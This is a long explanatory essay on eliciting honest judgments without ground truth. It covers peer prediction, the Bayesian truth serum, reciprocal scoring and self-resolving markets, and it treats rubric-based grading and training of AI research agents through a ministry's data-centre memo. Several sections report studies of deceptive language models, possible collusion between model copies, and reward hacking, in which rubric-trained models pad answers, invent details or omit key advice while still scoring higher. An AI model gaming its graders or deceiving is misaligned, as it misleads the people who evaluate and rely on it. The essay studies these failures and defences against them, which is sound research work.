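Experts do best by reporting what they think. Dissenters no longer gain by joining the majority, because saying "sound" commits them to an 80% forecast they consider too high. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, meaning nobody can gain by being the only one to change strategy.

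The organiser has to know the 80% and 60% figures in advance, and the experts must have a common prior, meaning they would hold the same beliefs if they had the same information. A website with thousands of product ratings could estimate these figures from past data. The ministry has never asked this question before, so it would have to guess them.

### The Bayesian truth serum

In 2004, Drazen Prelec of MIT found a way to do without those figures. His Bayesian truth serum asks people for their own answer and for a prediction of how everyone will answer. A person who gives answer k scores

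log(x(k) / y(k)) + Σ x(j) log(p(j) / x(j)),

where x(j) is the share of people who give answer j, p(j) is this person's prediction of that share, and y(k) is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions for answer k. The first term is positive if the person's answer is more common than people predicted. The second term, summed over all possible answers, penalises inaccurate predictions and is zero only for a perfect one.

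Suppose seven of the ministry's ten experts say "sound" and three say "unsound", with the same expectations as before.

| | The seven who say "sound" | The three who say "unsound" |
|---|---|---|
| Actual share giving this answer | 70% | 30% |
| Geometric mean of the predictions | 73.4% | 24.6% |
| Score for the answer | −0.047 | +0.198 |
| Score for the prediction | −0.028 | −0.022 |
| Total | −0.075 | +0.176 |

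The dissenters score better because their answer is more common than the group predicted. Experts who find the memo sound still have no reason to dissent, because experts on both sides expect the group to underestimate their own honest answer. People treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think, so they expect it to be more common than people on the other side do. A dissenter expects 40% of colleagues to say "unsound" and knows that the other side will predict only 20%. An expert who finds the memo sound expects 80% to agree and knows that dissenters will predict only 60%.

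According to *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026), the Bayesian Truth Serum requires people to share a common prior, although the organiser does not have to know it. The paper's guarantee is for very large groups, so ten experts may be too few. Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, tested the method on people, mainly with questions about what they recognised, and Frank and colleagues later found that it made answers to online surveys more honest. But the method only gives people a reason to report what they believe, and their beliefs may be wrong.

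### Reciprocal scoring

Reciprocal scoring is simpler to explain to participants. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) divide skilled forecasters into separate teams and ask each person to predict the other team's median forecast, with larger prizes for closer predictions.

Honest forecasting isn't the only equilibrium. Karger and colleagues imagine three people forecasting how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. Each can answer 0 without any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and they win a prize only if all three answers match. Agreeing on any of these numbers would be an equilibrium. But if everyone knows that one of them, Anna, always does the serious modelling, the other two have to do it as well to win.

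This argument depends on the assumption that everyone who works seriously on a question will arrive at the same number. That is plausible for next month's oil price but much less plausible for the value of control over patient records, on which two careful analysts may never agree.

A forecaster also has a reason to ignore information the other team lacks. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share information freely. If each member has a 10% chance of finding an obscure report, a team of fifty has only a 0.5% chance of missing it. If the ministry split its ten experts into two teams of five, each team would have a 59% chance of missing it, so an expert who found the report would often score better by leaving it out of the forecast.

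The method also depends on choosing good forecasters. According to *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, it takes around 100 questions to distinguish consistently accurate forecasters from lucky ones, though comparing their forecasts with other people's might identify good forecasters sooner. If the ministry chose its teams by such comparisons, it would be relying on agreement both to select the teams and to apply the method.

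### Whether it matched ordinary scoring

Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on ten questions with known resolution dates. In early June 2021, they asked 1,284 people to forecast quantities such as COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices on 30 June. They randomly assigned them to three groups. One group competed for $100 prizes based on actual outcomes, and another competed for the same prizes based on how close their forecasts were to those of a panel of superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier tournaments. The third group received prizes by lottery. A separate group of 17 superforecasters competed on actual outcomes.

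The table shows the median standardised error in each group (lower is better). The last column also accounts for how people spread their forecasts around their central estimate.

| Group | Central estimates | Full distributions |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Reciprocal scoring | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Scoring on outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

On central estimates, reciprocal scoring did almost exactly as well as scoring on outcomes (p = 0.40). On full distributions it did worse (p = 0.03), and its improvement over the lottery group was only about two thirds as large. The result on central estimates doesn't show that the methods are equally good. With standard errors of about 0.05 in each group, the true gap could be more than 0.1, which is over half of the 0.19 benefit of scoring on outcomes.

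This experiment is still the best evidence that scoring people against other people can motivate accurate forecasts. But participants knew they were trying to match proven forecasters, and the questions resolved within four weeks. It doesn't show what happens when two ordinary teams try to predict each other's views of 2036.

### Two teams that agreed

Karger and colleagues also ran a tournament on questions that nobody could ever resolve. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen strong forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 under each of 13 policies, such as a federal mask mandate.

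The wording of such questions can affect the forecasts. If someone asks how many people will die if there is a mask mandate, a forecaster may give a high number because governments are more likely to impose mandates when many people are dying. Karger and colleagues therefore asked about policies that took effect immediately, with everything else unchanged. The ministry could likewise ask what computing would cost if it built now and if it rented now. Both forecasts would get a score, even though the ministry will choose only one option.

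The two teams never communicated, but their rankings of the policies correlated at 0.83. They favoured a combination of masks and a three-week stay-at-home order, which they expected to save over 40,000 lives in 2020. Later studies also found that contact tracing and bans on large gatherings did relatively little, but found weaker evidence for stay-at-home orders.

The teams did much worse on the total number of deaths. Their median forecast for 2020 was 280,000, but the actual figure was about 379,000. For 2021 they predicted about 110,000, but nearly 317,000 people had died by the end of September. The ranking could still be right, since people can misjudge the size of an epidemic and still know which policies help most. But both teams had drawn on published models, clinical studies and news reports, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it looked.

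After the tournament, 19 participants completed an anonymous survey. Twelve said they had always reported their exact beliefs. The other seven said they had sometimes reported something else, though the average difference was only about 15%.

### Markets that settle themselves

A prediction market normally pays out when the outcome is known. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed one that pays out according to its own final forecast. People arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and give their own. After each forecast, the market closes with a small fixed probability. If the final forecast is r, someone who moved the forecast from q′ to q earns

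r log(q / q′) + (1 − r) log((1 − q) / (1 − q′)).

For example, if the final forecast is 80%, moving the market from 50% to 60% earns 0.10, while moving it from 50% to 40% loses 0.14. The last few people get a flat fee instead.

The flat fee exists because forecasters near the end could otherwise manipulate the result. If the next forecaster's number sets my payment, I can gain by exaggerating my confidence, since the next forecaster will partly believe me and confident forecasts that agree pay more. Exaggerating stops working once enough people with their own evidence forecast after me. The final forecast then stands in for the truth, and I do best by reporting my real belief.

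Srinivasan and colleagues prove a bound on how many later forecasters are needed to guarantee that a forecaster's honest belief is within one percentage point of the final forecast they should expect. It takes 45 if each person's private evidence points the right way 70% of the time, and 21 if it does so 80% of the time. These are worst-case figures, but a panel of ten would be well short of either.

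The proof also assumes that people share a common prior and that their evidence is independent given the truth. Ordinary prediction markets need the same independence assumption to guarantee honesty. That assumption would fail if all the forecasters had read the same thirty audits.

Srinivasan and colleagues leave experiments to future work. A sceptical review, *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), describes a market on whether scientific studies would replicate, which predicted 75% of the outcomes correctly. The replications took so long that the organisers paid out on the final prices. But the traders had expected the market to pay out on real results, so its success is little evidence about markets that will never do so. The review warns that a conventional market which pays out on its own price is a bubble, because nothing outside the market gives the price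 any value. Srinivasan and colleagues have a proof for their design, but it depends on traders expecting one another to be honest.

### Peer prediction between language models

Experts rarely write a bare "yes" or "no", and language models make it possible to apply peer prediction to whole texts. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, have several models answer the same question. A separate model, which can be much weaker, then estimates how likely each answer is before and after reading one of the others. An answer A earns

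log P(B given A) − log P(B)

for each other answer B, so it scores well if it helps the weak model predict what the others wrote. The idea is that someone who understands a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong, but someone who is confused can't predict a correct solution.

In one experiment, Qiu and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters to give deceptive answers, then retrained it using peer prediction scores. The retraining restored most of its lost accuracy, even though the model computing the scores had only 135 million parameters. Using a model judge with 7 billion parameters instead of peer prediction worked less well.

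Peer prediction also got better at detecting deception as the capability gap widened. Model judges did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size gap exceeded 100 times. Qiu and colleagues explain this by comparing the weak model to a juror. The less a juror can work out alone, the more they depend on witnesses, so an honest witness helps more and a deceptive one does more damage.

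The method was much less reliable at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. The table shows how scores correlated with correctness when the scored models had 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

| Parameters of the scoring model | Peer prediction | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
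| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

These correlations are low partly because each answer is either right or wrong. But with the largest scoring model, peer prediction favoured wrong answers. A wide gap doesn't always help either. A 3-billion-parameter model gave the honest version of a 7-billion-parameter model the higher score on only 44% of questions, whereas a 0.5-billion-parameter model did so on 80%. Qiu and colleagues recommend trying several scoring models on questions with known answers and keeping the best.

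The results depend even more on the subject. Averaged over topics, the correlation between peer prediction scores and accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Qiu and colleagues suspect that people and models start from more similar beliefs in scientific subjects. If so, the method is weakest on questions like whether a health service should own its machines.

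*Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard* (2024) applies a similar idea to reviews of academic papers. It scores each review by how much information the review shares with a second one, and the second review doesn't have to be correct. Rephrasing or padding a review raised its score less under this method than when GPT-4o was the grader.

Mytsyk and colleagues used the Bayesian truth serum to train a small model not to change its answers to agree with users. The group of respondents was 64 answers from the model to each true-or-false question, each with a prediction of how common "true" would be. Before training, the model changed its answer on 23% of questions when a user stated an opinion. Afterwards, it did so on 4%, and its accuracy under this pressure rose from 80% to 93%. The training used no answer key, and it could work because the model could often answer correctly without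 the pressure. On a question that the model gets wrong even without pressure, the same reward would train it to keep its wrong answer.

### When everyone says the same thing

All of these methods make honesty an equilibrium, but people might settle on a different one. In the peer prediction example, honest experts have an average Brier score of 0.18. If they all say "sound" without reading the memo, each scores 0.04, which is much better.

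Some of the newer methods remove this temptation. In a self-resolving market, people who just repeat the current forecast earn nothing. Under the truth serum, a unanimous group that predicts its own unanimity also scores zero. In the version Mytsyk and colleagues use, however, everyone's scores always sum to zero, so an honest group doesn't earn more on average. Two of their training runs ended with the model giving the same answer to everything. Once that happens, every response gets the same reward and the model has nothing to learn from.

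Asking many questions helps. *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025) rewards a pair of models using the determinant of a table of their joint answers. For yes-or-no questions, the determinant is the share of questions where both say yes times the share where both say no, minus the product of the two shares where they disagree. It is zero if either model always gives the same answer. But its size stays the same if a model swaps every yes and no, so the reward can't distinguish true answers from their opposites.

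Deliberate collusion is harder to prevent. Two friends on opposing teams could agree on their forecasts in advance, so Karger and colleagues suggest keeping membership anonymous and using more than two teams. Copies of a language model may be able to collude without communicating. Qiu and colleagues found that when at least two of four participants were deceptive, a 7-billion-parameter scoring model gave the deceptive ones higher scores. A much smaller scoring model gave the honest ones higher scores when two were deceptive, but its results were mixed when three were. The ministry shouldn't let one company's models make up half of its panel.

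### Errors that models share

People and models can also agree on a mistake without any intention to deceive. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often model judges make the same errors when choosing the better of two responses. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, they are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Ten judges built from five small open-weight models had a correlation of 0.21, so they were worth about 3.5. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were far more accurate, at 91% to 93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. If all three told the minister that the memo was sound, this would count as only 1.4 independent opinions.

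Errors were about as strongly correlated between leading models from different developers as between three Gemini models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) did find more overlap in errors among models from the same developer, but also among more accurate models. Adding small open-weight models to the leading ones made the panel equivalent to a larger number of independent judges. This improved majority decisions on a set of safety questions, but on the main test the three leading models alone were correct 93.3% of the time, against 91.5% for the mixed panel.

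Shared errors can make a majority vote less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) gives evidence for voting. On all seven tests, choosing answers by agreement among models from different families gave better results than having a single model check its own work.

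The two results are consistent, because a vote can easily beat a model that grades itself and still lose to the best model available. But people can only identify the best model by checking answers, and the ministry has no way to check answers to its central question. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure which errors the judges share. The ministry could use old building projects for this, although models may share different errors about the future of cloud computing.

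### The expert who is right and alone

Suppose one of the ministry's experts believes there is a 70% chance that the new centre will go over budget, and expects the other team's median to be 40%. In the model that Karger and colleagues use, forecasters care about both the truth and the prize. If the prize matters three times as much to this expert as the truth, the expert does best by reporting 47.5%, a quarter of the way from 40% to 70%. The minister therefore misses most of the expert's warning. Karger and colleagues reply that a forecaster facing a team with a strong record has little reason to expect it to be biased. That is reassuring for questions like those on which the team earned its record, but nobody has a record on ten-year computing projects.

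The Bayesian truth serum scores some minorities better because it rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. If three security specialists have found a flaw that nobody else suspects, the other experts will predict almost no dissent, and the three will get high scores for calling the memo unsound. Prelec and colleagues later turned this principle into a rule for choosing answers, which can select one that most people reject.

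But the rule helps a minority only if the rest of the group underestimates its size. Everyone in the ministry knows that privacy lawyers worry about foreign cloud companies. If the panel predicts that 40% will object on those grounds and only 30% do, the objectors lose points, even if they are right.

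## Grading research syntheses with rubrics

The memo's summary of the thirty audits is easier to grade than its recommendation, because anyone at the ministry can read the audits but nobody can look up what control over patient records is worth. A research synthesis draws on many sources to answer one question, and AI companies now sell "deep research" agents that search the web and write these. Evaluators often grade the syntheses with a rubric, which is a written list of criteria, usually weighted.

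A good synthesis has to do at least five things, and criteria capture some of them much better than others.

| What the synthesis must do | Example from the memo | How well a criterion can capture it |
|---|---|---|
| Cover the evidence that matters | It includes the audits of projects most like the ministry's | Well, if the author of the criterion knows the audits |
| Cite faithfully | Page 12 of an audit gives the figure that the memo takes from it | Well, since a grader can open the page |
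| Weigh conflicting evidence | Two audits blame overruns on different causes | Partly: a grader can see whether the memo mentions both, but not so easily whether it gives each the right weight |
| State its uncertainty | It gives a range around the 60% chance of staying within budget | Partly: a grader can see the range but may not know how wide it should be |
| Reach a conclusion that follows | The audits support building | Poorly, except for mistakes that the author foresaw |

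### Writing the criteria

For *ResearchRubrics* (2025), Sharma, Zhang and colleagues used three people for each question. One drafted the question and its criteria, another revised them with the first, and a third made a final independent review. The researchers didn't let language models draft any criteria, because people who review a model's draft may anchor on it. The work took more than 2,800 hours. Their "experts" had strong scientific or technical backgrounds and picked familiar topics, but they weren't necessarily specialists in the question. For *PRBench* (2025), Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues recruited 182 professionals in law and finance. The ministry would want at least one of its rubric's authors to have read the audits.

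Some criteria, such as "cites its sources", could apply to any report. These are easy to reuse but have little to do with the audits. *DR Tulu* (2025) also warns that models trained on a single general rubric learn to exploit the grader's biases. Question-specific criteria that a model writes from memory can't cover evidence missing from its training data. Still, specific criteria seem worth the effort. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), a generator trained to write criteria for each question gave a better training signal than general criteria written by people.

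Akyürek and colleagues say a good criterion should test one thing, include everything the grader needs, and be objective enough for most readers to agree on the verdict. It also shouldn't repeat another criterion, or a report would lose points twice for one mistake. "Describes the audits well" breaks most of these rules, whereas "States that 18 of the 30 projects stayed within budget" is fine.

Authors then assign weights. In PRBench they first choose a label, from "critically important" to "critically detrimental", and then a number between −10 and 10. Negative weights are for faults, such as discussing an irrelevant tax rule.

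Sharma and colleagues compared yes-or-no grading with grading that allows partial credit. With yes-or-no marks, model graders agreed with human experts at a macro F1 of 0.72 to 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement. Adding a "partially satisfied" option lowered this to between 0.53 and 0.57. Some of that drop is expected, because graders agree by chance less often when they have three options. Still, partial credit added little, because it didn't change the ranking of the three agents in the study.

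Adding short examples to a criterion raised agreement by up to about four points. Having a language model expand the wording lowered agreement by around twenty points, which is a good reason to keep criteria short.

Rubric writers should try out a rubric before using it. For *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026), a consultant with more than 15 years of experience checked the draft rubric for gaps and overlaps. The ministry could ask two officials to grade an old memo separately, then rewrite any criterion they disagree on.

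### Grading an extract from the memo

Sharma and colleagues calculate a report's score as

score = Σ w(i) m(i) / Σ of the positive w(i),

where w(i) is the weight of criterion i, and m(i) is 1 if the report meets it, 0.5 if it partly does and 0 if it doesn't. Meeting a negative criterion subtracts points.

Suppose the memo's summary of the audits reads: "Of thirty public computing projects, eighteen stayed within budget (Audit Office 2024, p. 12). A new centre therefore has a 60% chance of doing so. Most overruns came from late grid connections (Audit Office 2023, p. 40). The ministry should build."

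An official opens both pages and finds they support the memo. But the audits also show that only four of the thirty projects built a computing centre, and three of those went over budget. Two officials agree on every verdict below but choose different weights. The records officer mainly wants an accurate account of the audits, and the finance officer has to sign the contracts.

| Criterion | Met? | Records officer's weight | Finance officer's weight |
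|---|---|---|---|
| States how many projects stayed within budget | Yes | 4 | 2 |
| Cites pages that support its figures | Yes | 4 | 4 |
| Names the main cause of overruns | Yes | 3 | 2 |
| Reports separately on projects that built a computing centre | No | 2 | 5 |
| Gives a range for the chance of staying within budget | No | 1 | 3 |
| Recommends building without comparing the cost of renting | Yes | −1 | −4 |
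| Score | | 10/14 = 71% | 4/16 = 25% |

With a pass mark of 60%, the extract passes easily under one set of weights and fails badly under the other, though neither official has made a mistake. The ministry should agree on the weights before anyone reads the memo, because otherwise officials could choose the weights that favour the option they like.

A total score can also hide which criteria the report failed. Sharma and colleagues treat criteria with weights of 4 or 5 as mandatory, and note that a score of 60% could mean dangerous gaps or just a lack of polish. The finance officer could refuse any memo that fails a mandatory criterion, whatever its total score.

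Even the finance officer's rubric is easy to satisfy without better reasoning. Adding one sentence about the four computing centres would raise the memo's score from 25% to 56%, even if the memo still ignored the three overruns and recommended building.

### The main benchmarks

ResearchRubrics has 101 questions, ranging from historical analysis to consumer advice. When it came out in November 2025, the best agent scored 67.7% with partial credit and 61.5% without. By September 2026 the best score without partial credit was 79.8%, achieved by a system from the Chinese company Meituan, according to the company's own *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026). ChatGPT's research agent was second at 74.2%.

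DeepResearch Bench sets 100 PhD-level tasks, half in Chinese and half in English. A model writes criteria for each task under four headings (comprehensiveness, insight, instruction following and readability) and uses them to grade both the new report and a reference report. The score is

100 × new report's marks / (new report's marks + reference's marks),

so 50 means a tie. The top system on the public leaderboard had 56.0 in mid-September 2026, which corresponds to about 27% more marks than the reference. That isn't a demanding comparison, because Google's Gemini agent wrote the references in April 2025. The scale also has a low ceiling. If a reference had earned 80% of the available marks, a perfect report would score only 55.6.

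Sharma and colleagues criticise DeepResearch Bench as circular, since models write both its criteria and its reference reports. Its successor, DeepResearch Bench II, uses criteria that software extracted from articles by human experts. Experts spent over 400 hours reviewing these criteria. Meituan's team compared four systems on this benchmark, and the best met 51.4% of the criteria. All four did much better on presentation (81% to 87%) than on recalling information (42% to 46%), so a report can be well presented and still omit over half of the facts that an expert included.

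PRBench covers professional advice in law and finance rather than research reports. In November 2025, the best models, including GPT-5, scored about 0.5 out of 1, and below 0.4 on the harder questions. Those models are now more than a year old. Web search lowered the scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the harder questions because they relied on outside sources instead of giving a cohesive answer.

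Akyürek and colleagues also measured agreement between graders with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.59 between two experts and 0.60 between an expert and o4-mini, the model they chose as grader. The model therefore agreed with an expert about as well as another expert did, although neither figure is especially high.

Newer benchmarks rely more on automation. *DRBench Pro* (2026) builds trees of related facts from Wikipedia and turns each link into a criterion. It measures breadth across topics and depth within them, and combines the two with a geometric mean, so a report can't make up for shallow treatment by mentioning more topics.

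| Benchmark | Tasks | Criteria | Source of the criteria | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResearchRubrics | 101 | 2,593 | People with technical backgrounds | 79.8% (September 2026) |
| DeepResearch Bench | 100 | About 25 per task | A language model | 56.0, where 50 ties with the reference (September 2026) |
| DeepResearch Bench II | 132 | 9,430 | Expert articles, with expert review | 51.4% (September 2026) |
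| PRBench | 1,100 | 19,356 | Law and finance professionals | 0.51 in finance, 0.50 in law (November 2025) |
| *DRBench Pro* | 144 | 44,102 | Wikipedia, by software | 57.0% (October 2026) |

The percentages aren't comparable across rows. *DRBench Pro* has about 300 criteria per task, and nobody would want a report that met them all.

### Checking the citations

A rubric can include a criterion on citations, but it's often better to check them separately. In DeepResearch Bench, a model extracts each statement and the web address cited for it, removes duplicates, fetches the page and judges whether it supports the statement.

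Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statements they accompany, and citation recall is the share of statements needing support that have it. According to *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), the test set AstaBench-ScholarQA-CS2 reports both alongside its rubric score. Neither number is enough on its own. For example, an agent could get perfect precision by citing a source for one safe fact and leaving everything else unsourced.

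In the tests by Sharma and colleagues, Gemini's agent produced 111 citations with 81% accuracy, and Perplexity's produced 31 with 90%. Gemini therefore gave about 90 accurate citations and 21 inaccurate ones, while Perplexity gave about 28 and 3. A minister who wants leads to follow up might prefer Gemini's report, but Perplexity's would be safer to quote in parliament.

This check shows only that a page supports a statement. The page may be wrong, or come from a source with a financial interest, such as a company that sells data centres. A memo could quote ten favourable audits accurately and leave out twenty unfavourable ones. Catching that omission requires a coverage criterion and someone who knows what the memo should have covered.

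### What the author didn't foresee

Rubrics are good at finding omissions, because the rubric's author can list what should be there, but bad at recognising a sound idea that nobody listed. Suppose the memo suggested sharing the weather service's half-empty computing centre ten kilometres away. That could be the most valuable sentence in the memo, but it would score nothing on any of the six criteria. A negative criterion for "irrelevant material" might even lower the memo's score.

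DeepResearch Bench II has this problem too, because a report fails if it omits what the expert's article contains, even if it cites equally good evidence from elsewhere. EuroExec's checklists raised the same worry.

The criteria can also be wrong. In PRBench, independent experts agreed with 93.9% of the criteria they reviewed. The average task has nearly 18 criteria, so at that rate it would contain about one that another expert would reject.

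A report with excellent coverage can still reach the wrong conclusion. *RubricAtlas* (2026) uses requirements that recur in expert reports to find analyses missing from AI-written ones. It doesn't score the validity of arguments, because the general rules tested for judging validity need more validation. This design seems right to me, because a completeness score is useful as long as readers don't treat it as a judgment of the argument.

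Longer reports tend to meet more criteria. In ResearchRubrics, length and score correlated at about 0.24 to 0.28 for the Gemini and ChatGPT agents. Sharma and colleagues think this mostly reflects extra information rather than padding, but say that only an experiment that varies length while holding the information constant could show which it is. Even useful extra information takes time to read, which matters to a minister with only an hour, and few rubrics account for this.

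### Training models on rubric scores

Developers also use rubrics to train models. The model writes several answers to a question, a second model grades them against the rubric, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. This allows training on questions without ground truth, but it also rewards answers that score well because of any gap in the rubric.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions. They compared a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, and checked both against a panel of three leading models. With the weak grader, medical scores kept rising while the panel's scores levelled off. Among criteria that the grader had newly marked as met, the share that all three panel models rejected grew from 39% to 65%. The grader's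 typical errors included giving credit for meeting half of a two-part requirement or merely mentioning the right topic.

The stronger grader made far fewer mistakes, but training on the rubric still lowered the overall quality of the model's answers. The panel preferred the trained model's medical answers on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when it judged overall quality without the rubric. On a scale from 1 to 7, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

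The likely reason is that about 90% of the criteria's weight rewarded including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, while under 9% rewarded being correct or leaving something out. The trained model's answers became longer and contained more claims, including more false ones. Mahmoud and colleagues note that this evidence is correlational, but the criteria clearly favored adding material. A rubric's author can list twenty facts that belong in an answer much more easily than all the ways an answer can mislead.

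*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) also blames the weighted sum. Training a small model on medical rubrics raised its score from 26.6 to 32.1 on criteria like those used in training, but lowered it from 54.1 to 26.0 on separate physician-written criteria held out of training. When a user wrote only that their baby had a fever, the trained model replied with more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

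The researchers then edited the untrained model's answers to see how each change affected the rubric score. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the score by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by 0.9, about as much as paraphrasing an answer changed it. A model could therefore leave out the key advice, add a technical term and still score much higher.

Training on rubrics doesn't always do this much damage. In the same experiments, scores on a writing test rose from 49.2 to 64.6, and two model judges without a rubric nearly always preferred the trained model's writing. Its score on ResearchQA, whose criteria come partly from published survey papers, also rose from 51.8 to 62.9. But on science answers, one judge almost always preferred the trained model, while the other preferred the untrained one about 90% of the time. The judges' biases clearly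 affect these results, so it's hard to say whether the science answers improved.

*EvoRS* (2026) reports cruder forms of gaming. Some high-scoring answers contained word-count tags, unfilled placeholders and leftover template text. In role-play tasks, some answers used decorative inner monologue and invented details to look richer.

### Hidden, rotating and adversarial criteria

Hidden criteria are good at revealing gaming. The researchers would have missed the fall from 54.1 to 26.0 if they had looked only at the kind of criteria they trained on. But hiding some criteria doesn't stop the model from exploiting the visible ones, and developers who keep choosing whichever version does best on the hidden set will gradually optimize for that set too. Models can also find public criteria through web search. DeepResearch Bench II scores a criterion −1 if the supporting sentence cites the article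 the benchmark took its criteria from.

Varying the criteria during training helps somewhat. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) ignored a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each training step, so that no shortcut was rewarded every time. They measured quality with a stronger model not used in training. On science questions, the quality of an 8-billion-parameter model fell 21.5 points from its peak with a fixed rubric, 18.0 points with 30% of criteria dropped and 16.4 with 50%. In the medical experiments, dropping 60% was slightly worse than dropping none. Removing similar criteria together worked better, because otherwise a near-duplicate keeps rewarding the same shortcut.

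Stopping early would have helped more than rotating the rubrics. With the fixed rubric, quality on the science questions peaked at 67.5, while the best of these rotating rubrics averaged 57.4 late in training. It is hard to know when to stop, though, because the training score keeps rising. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest a signal that needs no outside judge. They have the model write answers while it can see the rubric, then measure how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. In their runs, this signal peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, plant known biases in a grader so that researchers can see when a model starts gaming it and test such warning signs.

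Another remedy is to keep easy points from offsetting a serious failure. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* groups related criteria and gives credit only if the answer meets all of them and avoids a specified failure, such as delaying urgent care. This method raised the score on the physicians' criteria from 26.0 to 36.8 without reducing coverage, but the score was still far below the untrained model's 54.1. Grouping also doesn't correct bad weights. If the records officer put the first three criteria for the memo in one group and the last three in another, the extract would earn 11 of 15 points, or 73%, slightly more than before.

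Developers can also add criteria as they discover new ways models game the rubric. *DR Tulu* does this during training by writing negative rules against gaming as it appears, according to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026). The model gets some reward for each trick before there is a rule against it.

*RubricArmor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks for the tricks before training begins. One model tries to write a bad answer that meets every criterion. If a separate judge confirms that the answer is seriously flawed, another model revises the rubric to catch it. This repeats for up to seven rounds. In one example, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia, and a rubric that checks only the capital gives it full marks.

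The revised rubrics picked the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the originals and 74.0% for the best competing method. They were hardly longer than the originals, so the improvement came from better criteria rather than more of them. Most of the gain depended on the attacking model writing out bad answers, since accuracy was only 71.7% when it just described possible flaws. Models trained on the revised rubrics also did best in 13 of 15 comparisons, including all those that controlled for length or style. This is indirect evidence of less gaming, because the researchers didn't measure gaming itself.

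The ministry could try this on its six criteria in an afternoon. An official would ask a model to write a misleading memo that gets full marks. The memo might mention the four computing centres in a footnote, give a range of 40% to 80%, and compare building with a rental price that no customer pays. The officials could then add a criterion requiring memos to explain why the ministry would do better than the three centres that went over budget. This works only if someone can recognise what is wrong with the misleading memo. RubricArmor uses a model for this step, and its developers warn that the model's mistakes can end up in the revised criteria.

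## Using a model as the judge

RubricArmor uses a model to recognise bad answers because there are too many for people to read. Cost is the usual reason for using a model judge. EuroExec's experts spent more than 4,000 hours grading. By contrast, *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) reports a cost of $0.31 to $7.28 per thousand comparisons of short answers, depending on which of five current models was the judge. The ministry could have a model read every draft of every memo and have its experts check a sample.

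### Setting up the judge

The ministry should settle the judge's prompt and scale before running it on the memo, because an official who keeps rewording the prompt will eventually get the verdict they want. The prompt should define each score and include whatever the judge needs to check facts. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (Guerra, Qu and Hu, 2026), small open-weight models rated answers that were known to be correct. Without an answer key, they gave a 4 or 5 out of 5 only 73.3% of the time, compared with 97.5% with the key. The ministry can give its judge the thirty audits, but it has no answer key for how much control over patient records is worth.

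A judge can score each memo separately or choose the better of two. Choosing avoids the problem of strict and lenient graders. To turn many such choices into scores, evaluators often use the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each text a strength γ and assumes that

P(i beats j) = γ(i) / (γ(i) + γ(j)).

Comparisons between pairs of memos can be used to give each memo a strength, so that a memo with strength 3 would beat one with strength 1 three times in four. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin, 2026) applied this method to 1,271 debate arguments and twelve open-weight models. The best model reached only moderate agreement with people on which of two arguments was better. It's hard to tell how bad that is without knowing how often two people would have agreed, and only one person had judged each pair.

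Judges should also rate attributes such as accuracy and clarity separately. In *JudgeProfile* (2026), when two model judges picked different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of their judgments about the answers' individual attributes. Much of their disagreement was probably about how much each attribute should count, which is for the ministry to decide.

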